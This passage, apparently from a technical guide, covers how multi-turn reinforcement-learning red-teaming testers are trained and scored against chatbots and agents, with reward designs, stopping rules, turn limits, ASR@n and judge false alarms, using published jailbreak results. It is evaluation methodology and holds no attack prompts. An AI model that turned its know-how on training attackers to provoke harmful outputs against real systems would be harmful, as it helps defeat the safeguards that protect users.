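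Checking a sample takes far less time. If reviewers read 100 of the conversations that the judge counted as successes and confirm 80, the confirmed share is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The shop could do this in an afternoon. Finding insults that the judge missed takes longer, because they are scattered among many polite conversations. If one in every 200 responses that the judge passes contains an insult, a sample of 100 of those responses will probably contain none.

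The cost of review also depends on the expertise it requires. Almost anyone can recognise an insult to a customer, but it may take a specialist to decide whether a set of technical instructions would work. Like the judge, a reviewer without that knowledge can mistake a confident tone for dangerous content.

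## Rules for ending a conversation

In many setups, a response that crosses the judge's threshold counts as a success and ends the conversation. Where the conversation ends determines how many rewards the tester can collect from it and which turns the tester can learn from.

### Three endings

If the shop allows five turns, a conversation with its chatbot can end in three ways. One is that the chatbot insults the customer, for example in turn 2. The judge scores the insult 0.9, the run stops and the tester gets its reward. This is a terminal state, because the tester has achieved its goal and can earn no more reward. Stopping here avoids running three more turns and adds a short conversation to the training data, in which the tester's last message is the one that provoked the insult. But nobody finds out whether the chatbot would have apologised in turn 3 or become ruder.

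The chatbot may also stay polite through turn 5, when the limit ends the conversation. The tester then gets nothing or a low score, depending on how the reward is defined. Since successes stop early, the longest conversations in the data are mostly failures.

Finally, the setup may discard a conversation if it goes off topic or if the tester's output is malformed, for example because it contains planning notes but no message for the customer. A discarded conversation has no reward, so it doesn't make the messages in it less probable, as a reward of 0 would in a group with some successes.

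*RL-MTJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the first two endings in one rule. A conversation stops as soon as the judge's score reaches a threshold or the turns run out, and the reward is the judge's score for the last response.

### Success at any turn or at the final turn

Suppose the shop's setup lets the conversation continue after the tester succeeds. The chatbot insults the customer in turn 2, apologises in turn 3 and stays polite until the end, so the judge's scores are 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. The tester has succeeded if a success at any turn counts, but has failed if only the final turn counts.

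Under Xiong and colleagues' rule, the two counts agree because the first success is always the final turn. They can still differ if one judge stops the conversation and another evaluates it. If the first judge misses the insult in turn 2, the conversation continues and the second judge finds a polite last response. If the first judge wrongly flags an insult in turn 1, the conversation ends before the real one.

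In *SEMA-Auto*, a follow-up to SEMA, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice matters. They ran eleven multi-turn methods on 159 HarmBench goals and counted successes both by the last response and by any of the first ten responses. The methods included GOAT and Crescendo, which are earlier and prompt a language model without training it. These are some of the results against Llama-3.1-8B.

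| Method | Last response harmful | Any of the first ten responses harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| Crescendo | 48.4% | 56.6% |
| X-Teaming | 50.3% | 62.6% |
| SEMA | 73.0% | 92.5% |
| SEMA-Auto | 77.4% | 88.1% |

GOAT scores far below the other methods when only the last response counts, but above Crescendo and X-Teaming when any response counts. If both rates describe the same conversations, in about six out of ten the target produced the harmful content and later ended on a response judged harmless. SEMA and SEMA-Auto also swap ranks, though with 159 goals neither 4.4-point lead is clearly more than chance. Counting any response gives SEMA more opportunities to succeed, since it always runs for seven turns while SEMA-Auto stops after 3.7 on average.

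A success rate that counts any turn up to a cap can be lower than one that counts only the last response. Jigsaw Puzzle, a method that uses many short turns, scored 61.6% against GPT-4.1-mini by the last response but 28.9% within the first ten turns, presumably because many of its successes came after turn ten.

Targets also tend to give a less harmful response after one that was nearly harmful enough. In conversations held by an untrained tester, Feng and colleagues found that a response scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 was followed by a lower score in 65.7% of cases and by a higher one in 23.1%. They attribute this to the tester, which tended to repeat its message almost unchanged. Part of the drop may be statistical, because scores selected for being unusually high are followed by lower ones on average.

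For the shop, success at any turn is the better definition, because an apology in turn 3 doesn't undo the insult in turn 2. However, false alarms add up over the turns. Counting only the last response treats each conversation as one attempt, so Feng and colleagues consider it the fairer comparison with single-message testers. But it also measures whether the tester stops at the right moment, and GOAT's 5.0% probably reflects poor timing more than an inability to provoke failures.

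If the reward depends only on the final turn and the conversation continues after an insult, training can discourage the messages that provoke insults. In the conversation with the apology, even the message that provoked the insult would earn only 0.1.

### A tester that decides when to stop

In SEMA-Auto, the tester itself ends the conversation when it concludes that the goal has been achieved. Feng and colleagues wanted to avoid a judge inside the loop because its verdicts vary somewhat even at the most deterministic setting. If a conversation ends whenever such a judge reports success, it will sometimes end on a mistaken verdict, and if the same judge does the final evaluation, that mistake can be counted as a success.

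Training the tester to stop proved difficult. Before reinforcement learning, it ended the conversation after 35.0% of outright refusals and carried on after 56.9% of responses that met the goal but included a disclaimer. Within one or two updates, it collapsed into either never stopping or always stopping after the first turn. Bonuses for correct decisions didn't help, because once no conversation in a group stops early, none earns the bonus for stopping, and the bonus creates no difference in reward for GRPO to learn from.

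Testers learned when to end a conversation once that decision was trained separately, using a label for each turn that marked whether the latest response had met the goal. These testers made the right decision up to 92% of the time on a balanced set of examples, where always making the same choice would score 50%. The threshold used to assign the labels also affected conversation length. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 increased the average from 1.02 turns to 2.47, while the final reward hardly changed.

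### When the tester earns more by failing

Ending a conversation at the first success can give the tester less reward for succeeding than for failing. For example, assume that the insult threshold is 0.5, the limit is five turns, and the tester's reward is the undiscounted sum of the response scores. In one conversation, the chatbot is curt throughout and each of its five responses scores 0.4, so none counts as an insult, but the tester earns 2.0. In another, a response scoring 0.1 is followed by an insult scoring 0.9, which ends the episode with a total of 1.0.

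| Reward rule | Five responses of 0.4 | 0.1, then 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, stop at success | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of scores, no stopping, later responses also 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Outcome only: 1 for a success, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, a tester that receives the sum of the scores, with a stop at success, earns twice as much by never getting an insult. The judge works correctly, but the tester is rewarded for every turn and success ends those rewards.

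Ending the conversation with an insult increases the tester's total reward only if the insult scores more than the tester could still collect by holding off. In turn 2, an insult scores 0.9, while the four remaining responses would total 1.6 at 0.4 each. In turn 5, an insult still scores 0.9, but holding off would add only 0.4. A tester that can keep the chatbot's responses at 0.4 therefore does best by waiting until the last turn to provoke the insult, for a total of 2.5. A tester with less control over the timing may learn to avoid insults altogether.

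The same problem also occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes two forms of it. If every step earns a positive reward, the program puts off the end of the episode (survival bias). If every step earns a negative reward, it ends the episode as soon as possible (termination bias). Both arise because the terminal state has an implicit value of 0, which is worse than continuing when rewards are positive and better when they are negative. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a small test for such biases. A program can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. A program biased towards ending early does well in the −1 version and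 poorly in the +1 version.

Termination bias could affect a tester too. Suppose the shop deducts 0.2 for every polite response to make its tester hurry, so five polite responses reduce its reward by 1.0. If a malformed message ends the episode with a reward of 0, the tester earns more reward by writing nonsense at once than by trying and failing.

Removing the stopping rule reverses the ranking of the two conversations, as the table's second row shows, but the figure of 3.7 assumes that the chatbot keeps insulting the customer, and it rewards the tester four times for what may be one failure. An outcome reward avoids both this repetition and the incentive to avoid success. Some forms of reward shaping also remove that incentive while keeping a reward for every turn.

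The rule of Xiong and colleagues, which gives the last response a graded score, also passes this test, since 0.9 is higher than 0.4, but it leaves a smaller distortion. A response that scores 0.55 in turn 2 ends the conversation with a reward of 0.55, so a tester that expects 0.9 in turn 3 would do better to stay below the threshold in turn 2.

With an outcome reward, discounting is enough to encourage early success. At a discount factor of 0.9, a success is worth 0.9 in turn 2 but only about 0.66 in turn 5. Discounting doesn't fix the sum of scores, though. At the same factor, the five curt responses total 1.64 and the conversation with the insult totals 0.91. No discount factor between 0 and 1 reverses this order, because any factor that shrinks the later scores of 0.4 also shrinks the 0.9 in turn 2.

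### Turn limits as endings or interruptions

When the limit cuts off a polite conversation after turn 5, should the tester treat it as over? Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. In the first, the limit belongs to the task. A test that gives every tester exactly five turns is of this kind. Nothing can follow turn 5, so the value of the state after it is zero, and the value that the critic should learn for the last step is simply

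last reward.

In the second case, the task has no limit and the designer stops episodes only to save time or to collect more varied experience. Real customers can write to the shop as often as they like, so a five-turn limit in training may be no more than a convenience. The ending is then a truncation, and the critic should learn

last reward + γ × estimated value of the state reached.

Suppose the fifth response scores 0.2 and the critic estimates that further turns would add 0.6. Without a discount, the last step is worth 0.2 if the estimate is left out and 0.8 if it is included. With an outcome reward of 1 for an insult, the critic's estimate is the estimated probability that the chatbot would still have insulted the customer if the conversation had continued.

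Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the difference with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When they treated the time limit as part of the task and gave the program the remaining time as an input, it learned to leap forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. They also trained a program in episodes of only 200 steps, treating the limit as a truncation and estimating the value of the last state. That program kept hopping for at least a million steps.

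A tester that learns with a fixed limit of five turns may rush its messages in a way that would fail with a patient customer. If it instead learns from estimated values and then faces a five-turn test, it may spend turn 5 preparing for a sixth turn that the test doesn't allow.

If the limit is part of the task, the tester also needs the number of remaining turns as input. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task called the Last Moment problem. The program starts in a safe state where it gets no reward. Jumping gives a reward of 1 but leads into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step, so the best plan is to wait and jump at the last step. A program with no information about time can't learn this plan and does best by never jumping. The tester that held the chatbot at 0.4 until turn 5 faced much the same timing problem.

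A tester that reads the whole conversation can count the turns so far. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is enough to work out the time remaining if the limit never varies. If some conversations allow five turns and others ten, the tester also needs to know the limit. Otherwise, a polite conversation looks the same after turn 3 whether two or seven turns remain. If the chance of an insult is 0.2 with two turns left and 0.6 with seven, and both cases are equally common, the critic learns to predict 0.4, which is wrong for both.

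Without a critic, GRPO simply totals the rewards that each conversation earned. It therefore treats a turn limit as a real ending even if the designer meant it as a convenience. Estimating what would have followed requires the critic of PPO or a separate estimator. *Value Probes* (2026) defines a suitable quantity for red-teaming conversations:

V(s) = r(s) + γ × the highest expected V(s′) that any next message can achieve

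Here r(s) is the judge's score of the latest response and s′ is the conversation after one more turn. The definition is used there to decide which branches of a search to continue, but such an estimate could also stand in for the missing part of a truncated conversation. It would have to be accurate, because otherwise the tester could earn reward from conversations that the estimator overrates but that never lead to an insult.

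### How DialTree removes conversations from training

DialTree, the system of Guo and colleagues, uses all three endings. At each turn, the tester writes several alternative messages, and each message and its response start a new branch of a tree. A branch stops growing when the judge's score passes 0.5 or after five turns. Each path from the start to the end of a surviving branch counts as one conversation and gets the all-or-nothing reward described earlier. The reward formula counts a success at any turn, but since a branch stops at its first success, the successful turn is always the last one.

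Before assigning rewards, the system removes branches that are malformed, off-topic or in excess of a maximum number per turn. It picks the surplus branches at random, so removing them reduces the amount of data without favouring any kind of message. The other two removals depend on what the tester wrote, so they change what the tester learns.

Suppose the tester holds eight conversations for one goal, of which two succeed, two stay on topic but fail, and four go off topic. The setup can remove the four off-topic conversations or score them as failures. GRPO's formula gives the following advantages.

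| Conversation | Off-topic conversations removed | Off-topic conversations scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Failure on topic | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Off topic | no update | −0.58 |

If off-topic conversations are removed, the tester learns which on-topic messages work but gets no direct signal to stay on topic. But when four conversations succeed and the other four go off topic, removal leaves only rewards of 1, so the tester learns nothing. Counting the off-topic conversations as failures would teach it to stay on topic.

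DialTree had a similar problem with malformed messages. Supervised training had taught the tester to write its reasoning and its message in a fixed format, and almost all its outputs were valid at first, but during reinforcement learning the share of invalid outputs rose above 70%. In one run, within 40 training steps, nearly every conversation contained a malformed turn and the reward fell almost to zero. Guo and colleagues suspect that updates against unsuccessful conversations also made the format markers in them less probable. The system removed malformed branches without penalising them, so the reward did nothing to counteract this. Exempting the markers from these updates kept the share of conversations with malformed turns below half for most of the training.

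Even so, removing the bad branches was much better than leaving them in. The smaller experiment that showed that the topic filter helped against Llama also covered the format filter and two more targets.

| Filters in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and topic | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% |
| Topic only | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Format only | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
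| Neither | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% |

The average loss without either filter is 25 points. The experiment compares removing bad branches with letting them continue, take up places in the tree and possibly earn reward. But Guo and colleagues didn't test scoring bad branches as failures, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing them is better.

Removal has an advantage over a score of 0 when the topic filter wrongly rejects a good message, because removal only wastes the message, while a score of 0 teaches the tester to avoid it. DialTree's filter uses a classifier that labels each message as following from the goal, neutral towards it or contradicting it, and the filter accepts messages with either of the first two labels. An unrelated remark about the weather would normally count as neutral, so the filter may let obvious changes of subject through.

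The order of the checks also matters, and the paper describes it in two different ways. In the text, the system first checks whether a response is harmful and considers removal only if it isn't. In the pseudocode, the system removes an off-topic message before the target answers. If the shop's tester sent an off-topic message that would lead the chatbot to insult the customer, the first version could record the insult, but the second would remove the message before the chatbot replied.

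Other designs penalize invalid outputs. In SEMA-Auto, Feng and colleagues subtract a penalty of up to 1 for malformed stopping decisions. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of environments for training AI agents in scientific discovery, an invalid reply uses up one turn and two in a row end the episode. The agent receives the reason for the error and the correct format, so it has a chance to recover.

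Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia treat equipment faults differently from tester faults in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. They exclude an attempt from the update if the target returns an empty response or the program can't read the judge's output, and they record these cases separately. If the tester omits information its message had to contain, the attempt counts as a failure.

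This principle seems better for the shop. If a chatbot returns nothing because its server has crashed, the tester learns nothing about the message it sent, so the attempt should be excluded. The tester is responsible for sending an off-topic message and should normally be penalized for it, unless the topic filter is too unreliable to base a penalty on.

### Success rates on the remaining conversations

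A success rate calculated after off-topic conversations are removed measures only how often the tester succeeds when it stays on topic. In the group of eight, two of the four remaining conversations succeeded, so this rate is 50%, compared with 25% of all the conversations that the tester started. The rate can rise merely because the tester goes off topic more often in conversations that would have failed.

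Removing off-topic conversations at every turn biases the results towards early success, because longer conversations have to pass the filter more often. Suppose the shop's tester starts 1,000 conversations. If none went off topic, 300 would succeed in turn 2 and 700 would remain polite through turn 5. But suppose the filter removes 20% of the remaining conversations at each turn, regardless of how they would have ended. About 192 of the successes pass both of their checks, but only about 229 of the failures pass all five. The success rate among the conversations left is 46%, compared with 30% if none were removed and 19% of all the conversations started.

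A tree distorts the count in the other direction. Suppose the tester writes two messages at each turn and the limit is three turns. If one of the first two messages succeeds, its branch stops, while the other branch doubles twice and ends as four unsuccessful conversations. Only one conversation in five is then counted as a success, even though half of the opening messages succeeded.

These problems affect rates measured during training. For their published success rates, Guo and colleagues switched off the tree search and reported the percentage of the 200 test goals that the tester achieved, so the branches removed in training don't shrink the denominator. A team tracking its tester's progress during training should also divide by all the conversations started, and report the removed ones separately. If 579 of 1,000 conversations have been removed, as in the example above, a success rate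 of 46% is mostly a result of the filtering.

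## Turn limits, repeated attempts and the reported success rate

Suppose the shop's chatbot has a 10% chance of insulting the customer in each turn, regardless of what came before. A tester that stops at the first insult succeeds in 41% of its conversations with a five-turn limit and 96% with a thirty-turn limit, even though the chatbot and the tester are the same in both cases.

A longer limit also allows failures that take several turns to develop. If a chatbot turns rude only in the sixth exchange about a refund, a five-turn test will give a success rate of 0%, no matter how many conversations it includes. The cause of a high rate matters because the developer has to make every reply safer if the chatbot simply had more chances to fail, but has to find out what a long conversation does to it if the failures develop over several turns.

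A success rate that rises with the limit doesn't settle this. If any harmful response counts, every success within five turns is also a success within thirty, so the same tester's rate can only rise or stay level. It is more useful to look at each turn separately:

h(t) = successes in turn t / conversations that reach turn t

If h(t) stays constant, each extra turn is just another chance to succeed. If it rises, earlier turns are making later ones more likely to succeed. A falling h(t) is harder to interpret, because the easy goals succeed early and mostly hard ones remain for later turns.

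### One long conversation against several short ones

A more direct test fixes the number of messages per goal and varies only how the tester divides them into conversations. With thirty messages, the shop could hold one conversation of thirty turns or six of five turns each. The table shows the chance of at least one insult for three imaginary chatbots.

| Chatbot | One conversation of 30 turns | Six conversations of 5 turns |
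|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of an insult in every turn | 96% | 96% |
| No insults in the first five turns, then 10% per turn | 93% | 0% |
| 10% in each of the first two turns, then on its guard | 19% | 72% |

The target has to start each short conversation with no memory of the others, but the tester can be run with or without a record of them. A tester that can read its earlier failures can improve from one conversation to the next. Running the short conversations with and without this record would separate what the tester learns from what a long conversation does to the target. The tester should also have been trained for the conversation length being tested, since one trained on five-turn conversations may open slowly and waste its only message in a one-turn conversation.

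Many published comparisons don't hold the number of messages equal. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the gain to gradual steering and to feedback from the target's responses. But if five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat lower because some goals are harder than others, so the steering may have contributed to the gain, but these two rates alone don't show how much. *MultiBreak* (2026) also finds more failures with several turns than with one, but it compares a whole conversation with a single message.

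*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a fairer design, giving each multi-turn method one conversation of up to five turns and the single-message methods roughly as many calls to the target. PAIR, for example, may send five messages and revise them as it goes, but the target sees each one without the earlier ones.

When a success in any of N turns counts, Feng and colleagues suggest a related comparison with the rate at which a single-message tester succeeds within N attempts. A multi-turn tester that falls below this rate does worse than giving the single-message tester up to N attempts.

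Belaire and colleagues compared targets with and without memory, which comes close to a test with equal numbers of messages. Most methods did better against the targets without memory.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn methods on 159 HarmBench goals under two budgets. The first kept each method's original settings and allowed up to 50 messages per goal. The second allowed at most 10 messages, with three retries per turn and no restarts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5, the success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8% for X-Teaming and from 81.1% to 45.9% for CoA, while Crescendo's went from 24.1% to 24.8%. Some of X-Teaming and CoA's lead over Crescendo therefore came from being allowed to search longer. Because the smaller budget cut both messages and restarts, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of long conversations from that of restarts.

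### Success rates under longer limits

*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the RL-MTJail paper, trained testers with a limit of five turns and then evaluated them with other limits, using one conversation per goal. Against Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate levelled off at about four turns. Against Llama-3.1-8B, which was harder to provoke, it rose more slowly and kept rising beyond the five turns used in training, levelling off at around seven or eight in a comparison with other methods. The paper left out Gemma-2-9B because its context window is too short for the longer conversations.

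Xiong and colleagues take the rise in success rate past turn five as a sign that the learned behaviour carries over to longer conversations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their conversations stop at the first success, so a longer limit can't lower the rate. Even a tester that merely repeated itself could show some rise. Their comparison with other methods is more convincing. A short limit favours a tester that rushes, but theirs kept its lead when slower methods also had more turns.

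The effect is much larger in Belaire and colleagues' results. Against Llama-3.1-8B with memory, their tester succeeded in 62.5% of cases within five turns and in 95.0% within thirty. The table gives both rates for all eight methods, along with the success rate that six separate five-turn conversations would achieve if they were independent and every goal were equally hard.

| Method | Within 5 turns | Within 30 turns | Six independent five-turn conversations (calculated) |
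|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | 62.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| X-Teaming | 41.0% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
| MTSA | 28.4% | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| Ferret | 23.8% | 82.5% | 80.4% |
| PAIR | 22.6% | 52.5% | 78.5% |
| HARM | 17.5% | 22.0% | 68.5% |
| APRT | 14.2% | 45.0% | 60.1% |
| WildTeaming | 10.3% | 76.1% | 47.9% |

For most methods, repeated chances would be enough to explain the increase. HARM gained almost nothing from 25 more turns. WildTeaming ranked last of the eight methods within five turns but fifth within thirty, and it succeeded far more often than the calculation predicts. Differences in difficulty between goals can't explain WildTeaming's result, because they make separate attempts less productive.

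The two columns may not be comparable, however. The five-turn results come from "HarmBench data" and the thirty-turn results from HarmBench's validation set, and the paper doesn't state that both sets of results use the same goals. Its appendix also gives 97.0% instead of 95.0% for the main tester, and 87.0% instead of 77.0% for MTSA.

The timing of the successes is another reason to treat the rise from 62.5% to 95.0% as a rough indication. With a five-turn limit, the main tester needed 3.8 turns on average when it succeeded. If the thirty-turn runs began in the same way, the additional successes came in turn 6 at the earliest, and the average would have to be at least 4.5. The reported average is 4.1. This isn't a contradiction, because that figure covers several targets and sets of goals, but successes on the others would have to come sooner.

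The five-turn averages also help to show whether extra turns do more than add chances to succeed. If a goal's chance of success is the same in every turn, the first success is most likely in turn 1, because later turns count only if the earlier ones failed. Among successes within five turns, the average turn of first success then can't exceed 3, apart from random variation, whatever the mix of easy and hard goals. Against Llama with memory, the averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.97, so success evidently became more likely as the conversation went on.

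The averages were also above 3 with the forgetful Llama, ranging from 3.53 to 4.97, even though a long conversation can't weaken its resistance. Much of the rise therefore probably came from the testers, which either learned from earlier refusals or tended to start slowly.

Some testers make little use of extra turns. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a tester called Slingshot against an AI assistant that can use tools, for example to send emails. Slingshot's messages converged on short instructions rather than the elaborate persuasion they had expected it to learn. On the hardest tasks, success during training peaked at 73.1% for a version limited to one message and 77.4% for a version allowed up to three turns.

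The success criterion makes this result easier to trust than most. An attempt counts as a success only if the software around the assistant confirms that the assistant carried out the forbidden action, so no judge has to interpret the wording of a response. But three turns leave little room to build up an attack gradually, and an assistant that acts on instructions may fail differently from a chatbot that only talks. The finding is a good reason to include a single-message tester in every comparison, but it doesn't rule out failures that emerge only in longer conversations, such as a refund conversation that turns rude in the sixth exchange.

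### Two meanings of ASR@n

Researchers often write the attack success rate as ASR@n, where n is the number of chances per goal. Some count each turn within a conversation as a chance, and others count each separate attempt.

| Source | Figure | What the tester may use per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | ASR@5 | One conversation of up to 5 turns |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | ASR@1 | One conversation of up to 5 turns |
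| Xiong and colleagues | ASR@3 | Three conversations of up to 5 turns each |

The first two figures have different labels but allow the same number of messages, while the third allows up to fifteen. Xiong and colleagues use ASR@3 for their main results and explain it in a footnote, but they switch to ASR@1 for the experiments with longer limits, so readers can't compare the two sets of results directly.

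For independent attempts with the same success probability p, the rate within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 30%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 66%. This is the highest expected result for an average rate of 30% if each goal's chance of success stays the same across attempts. If the tester always succeeds on three goals out of ten and never on the other seven, its average is also 30%, but three attempts do not raise it. Real lists of goals fall somewhere between these two cases.

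A success rate over several attempts doesn't determine the rate for one attempt either. Against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, Xiong and colleagues report 84.5% within three attempts. The rate for one attempt could be anything from 46%, if all goals are equally hard, to 84.5%, if repetition never helps. Belaire and colleagues report 62.5% for one five-turn conversation with the same model, which falls inside that range. Even if the two teams had used the same judge, these numbers wouldn't show whose tester does better in a single conversation.

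A team that keeps its results for each goal can avoid the problem. If c of n attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in ten attempts, the chance for k = 3 is 71%. Averaging this over the goals gives ASR@3 without assuming that they are all equally hard.

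The choice of n can also change which method looks better. Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo's and X-Teaming's ways of writing messages, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Crescendo's follows one fixed plan with some randomness, while X-Teaming's works through a list of different plans. Crescendo's reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's improved gradually to a similar level, so stopping after two or three runs would have made Crescendo's look clearly better.

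### How judge errors build up

Every extra response also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless responses is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a rate of 2% per response, for example, the chance is about 18% over 10 responses.

| Harmless responses per goal | Goals wrongly counted as successes |
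|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 15 (three conversations of five turns) | 26% |
| 30 | 45% |

A shop whose chatbot never insults anyone would therefore see a success rate of about 45% in a thirty-turn test. Keeping the false success rate below 5% at that length would require a judge that flags no more than about one harmless response in 600.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports each judge's false positive rate alongside its accuracy because false positives raise the reported success rate. For a multi-turn test, a reader needs the false positive rate per response and the number of responses judged. A judge has about as many chances to produce a false positive in one long conversation as in several short ones with the same total number of messages, which is another advantage of comparing them at equal totals.

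If the judge's errors are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how many conversations are wrongly counted as successes. A judge that always misclassifies a particular apology will do so every time the chatbot repeats it. The errors will then be concentrated in a few conversations, and fewer conversations will be miscounted than the formula predicts. A trained tester raises the number if it has learned to elicit the responses that the judge misclassifies.

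Some errors are random. Feng and colleagues reran X-Teaming's judge on the same responses from conversations it had stopped as successful, and its verdict met the stopping rule again in only 92.0% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each method's success against GPT-5 remains under a stricter check. In the "own judge" column below, each method uses the judge it came with. In the other two columns, a success counts only if three different judges agree.

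| Method | Own judge, original budget | Three judges, original budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

FITD drops from second place to last. With its own judge, the smaller budget had lowered its success rate by only 5.7 points, so checking only the budget would have made it look robust. The judges that came with CoA and FITD answer only yes or no, and Zhang and colleagues consider them more permissive than the five-level scale used for the other methods.

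Some of the lost successes may have been real, since requiring three judges to agree excludes any success that one of them missed. A method's own judge may also have ended some conversations too early to satisfy the other two. FITD's true success rate may therefore be higher than 12.0%, though it is almost certainly lower than 71.1%.

### Turns to success

Many papers also report how quickly a tester succeeds, usually as the average number of turns in its successful conversations. Because this average leaves out failures, a tester that often fails can still look fast.

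Suppose the shop has ten goals, two easy and eight hard, and a limit of five turns. The first tester achieves only the two easy goals, both in turn 2. The second also achieves both easy goals in turn 2, and then achieves six of the hard ones in turn 4. The first tester averages 2.0 turns per achieved goal and the second averages 3.5, because its six additional successes took more turns.

A tester that gets better at hard goals can appear to slow down if turns are averaged only over successes. In Belaire and colleagues' results against GPT-5.4-mini with memory, X-Teaming averaged 4.0 turns per success and their own tester 4.68, but X-Teaming succeeded in 2% of cases and their tester in 41%. If each failure counts as five turns, the limit, the averages become 4.98 and 4.87 and the order reverses. Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect within a single tester, which took more turns to succeed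 on goals where more of the other methods had failed.

Averages over attempts have the same weakness. *SIR* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, compares its method with a rival called MUZZLE by the average number of attempts needed for a first success, with ten attempts allowed per task. The average covers only the tasks that a method eventually solved, and the paper points out that this favours MUZZLE, whose successes were concentrated on the easiest ones. SIR still needed about half as many attempts. Two other methods in the study never adapt to the target, so their average is 1 by definition, the lowest in the comparison. The average therefore means little on its own. Attempts also differ in effort, because MUZZLE makes a series of preliminary model calls before each one.

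For Slingshot, Nellessen and Kachman report that training cut the average number of attempts to the first success from 52.3 to 1.3. These averages also cover only solved tasks, with at most 100 attempts at each. A task with a 1% chance of success per attempt takes 100 attempts on average, but if the count stops at 100 and leaves out runs that never succeeded, the average is about 42. The figure of 52.3 before training is therefore probably too low. The improvement was real, because the success rate over all tasks also rose steeply. Without that rise, the fall to 1.3 could have meant that the trained tester solved only a few easy tasks.

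A safer way to show speed is to give the share of all goals achieved by turn 1, by turn 2 and so on up to the limit. Failures then stay in the denominator, and readers can see where the curve levels off. Another option is to compare two testers only on the goals that both achieved. In the shop's example, both would average 2.0 turns.

### What a report has to state

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. Researchers could avoid much of this by reporting what one attempt consists of, how many turns and attempts each goal allows, and whether a success counts in any turn or only in the last. Readers also need to know which judge the team used, its threshold and its false alarm rate per response, what memory the target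 had, and how many goals the team tested, including those whose conversations it discarded.

For the shop, this takes only a few lines: "We tested 200 goals with one conversation each, of up to five turns, and the chatbot received the whole conversation. In 58 conversations (29%), the judge scored at least one response above 0.9. We discarded no conversations. Of 500 replies from these conversations that human checkers found polite, the judge had wrongly flagged five." With a false alarm rate of 1% per reply, the judge would mistakenly count about 5% of five-turn conversations without an insult as successes. A reader can therefore work out that the true success rate is probably nearer 25% than 29%.

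## Rewarding only the outcome or every turn

A tester that succeeds in 29% of its conversations has many successes to learn from. Early in training, the rate may be closer to 1%, roughly what an untrained model achieved against GPT-4 Turbo. At that rate, it matters a great deal whether the tester gets a reward only for the result or also for each response. Researchers call an outcome reward sparse because it comes once per conversation, and a per-turn reward dense because it follows every response.

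### Why outcome rewards are hard to learn from

Suppose GRPO runs 32 conversations for one goal, and the reward is 1 for an insult and 0 otherwise. If each conversation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all 32 fail is 0.99³², or about 72%, and the tester then gets no reward signal. At a 10% success rate, the chance that all 32 fail drops to about 3%. A weak tester therefore learns much more slowly than a fairly good one.

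Differences between goals make this worse. If one goal in ten has a 10% chance of success and the other nine have none, the average success rate is 1%, but about 90% of groups are empty. Larger groups help only with goals that can succeed, and a goal with a 1% success rate still needs about 300 conversations per group to bring the share of empty groups down to 5%.

A graded outcome reward, such as the judge's score for the last response, rarely leaves a group without a learning signal, because the scores nearly always differ a little. However, GRPO then amplifies noise in the judge's scores along with real progress.

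When a success does occur, GRPO gives it a large advantage. If one conversation in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Every turn in a conversation gets the same advantage. If the message in turn 3 eventually led to the insult in turn 5, the greeting in turn 1 and a pointless question in turn 4 still get 2.65. One of the failed conversations may have contained an equally good third message and failed through bad luck, but that message gets −0.38.

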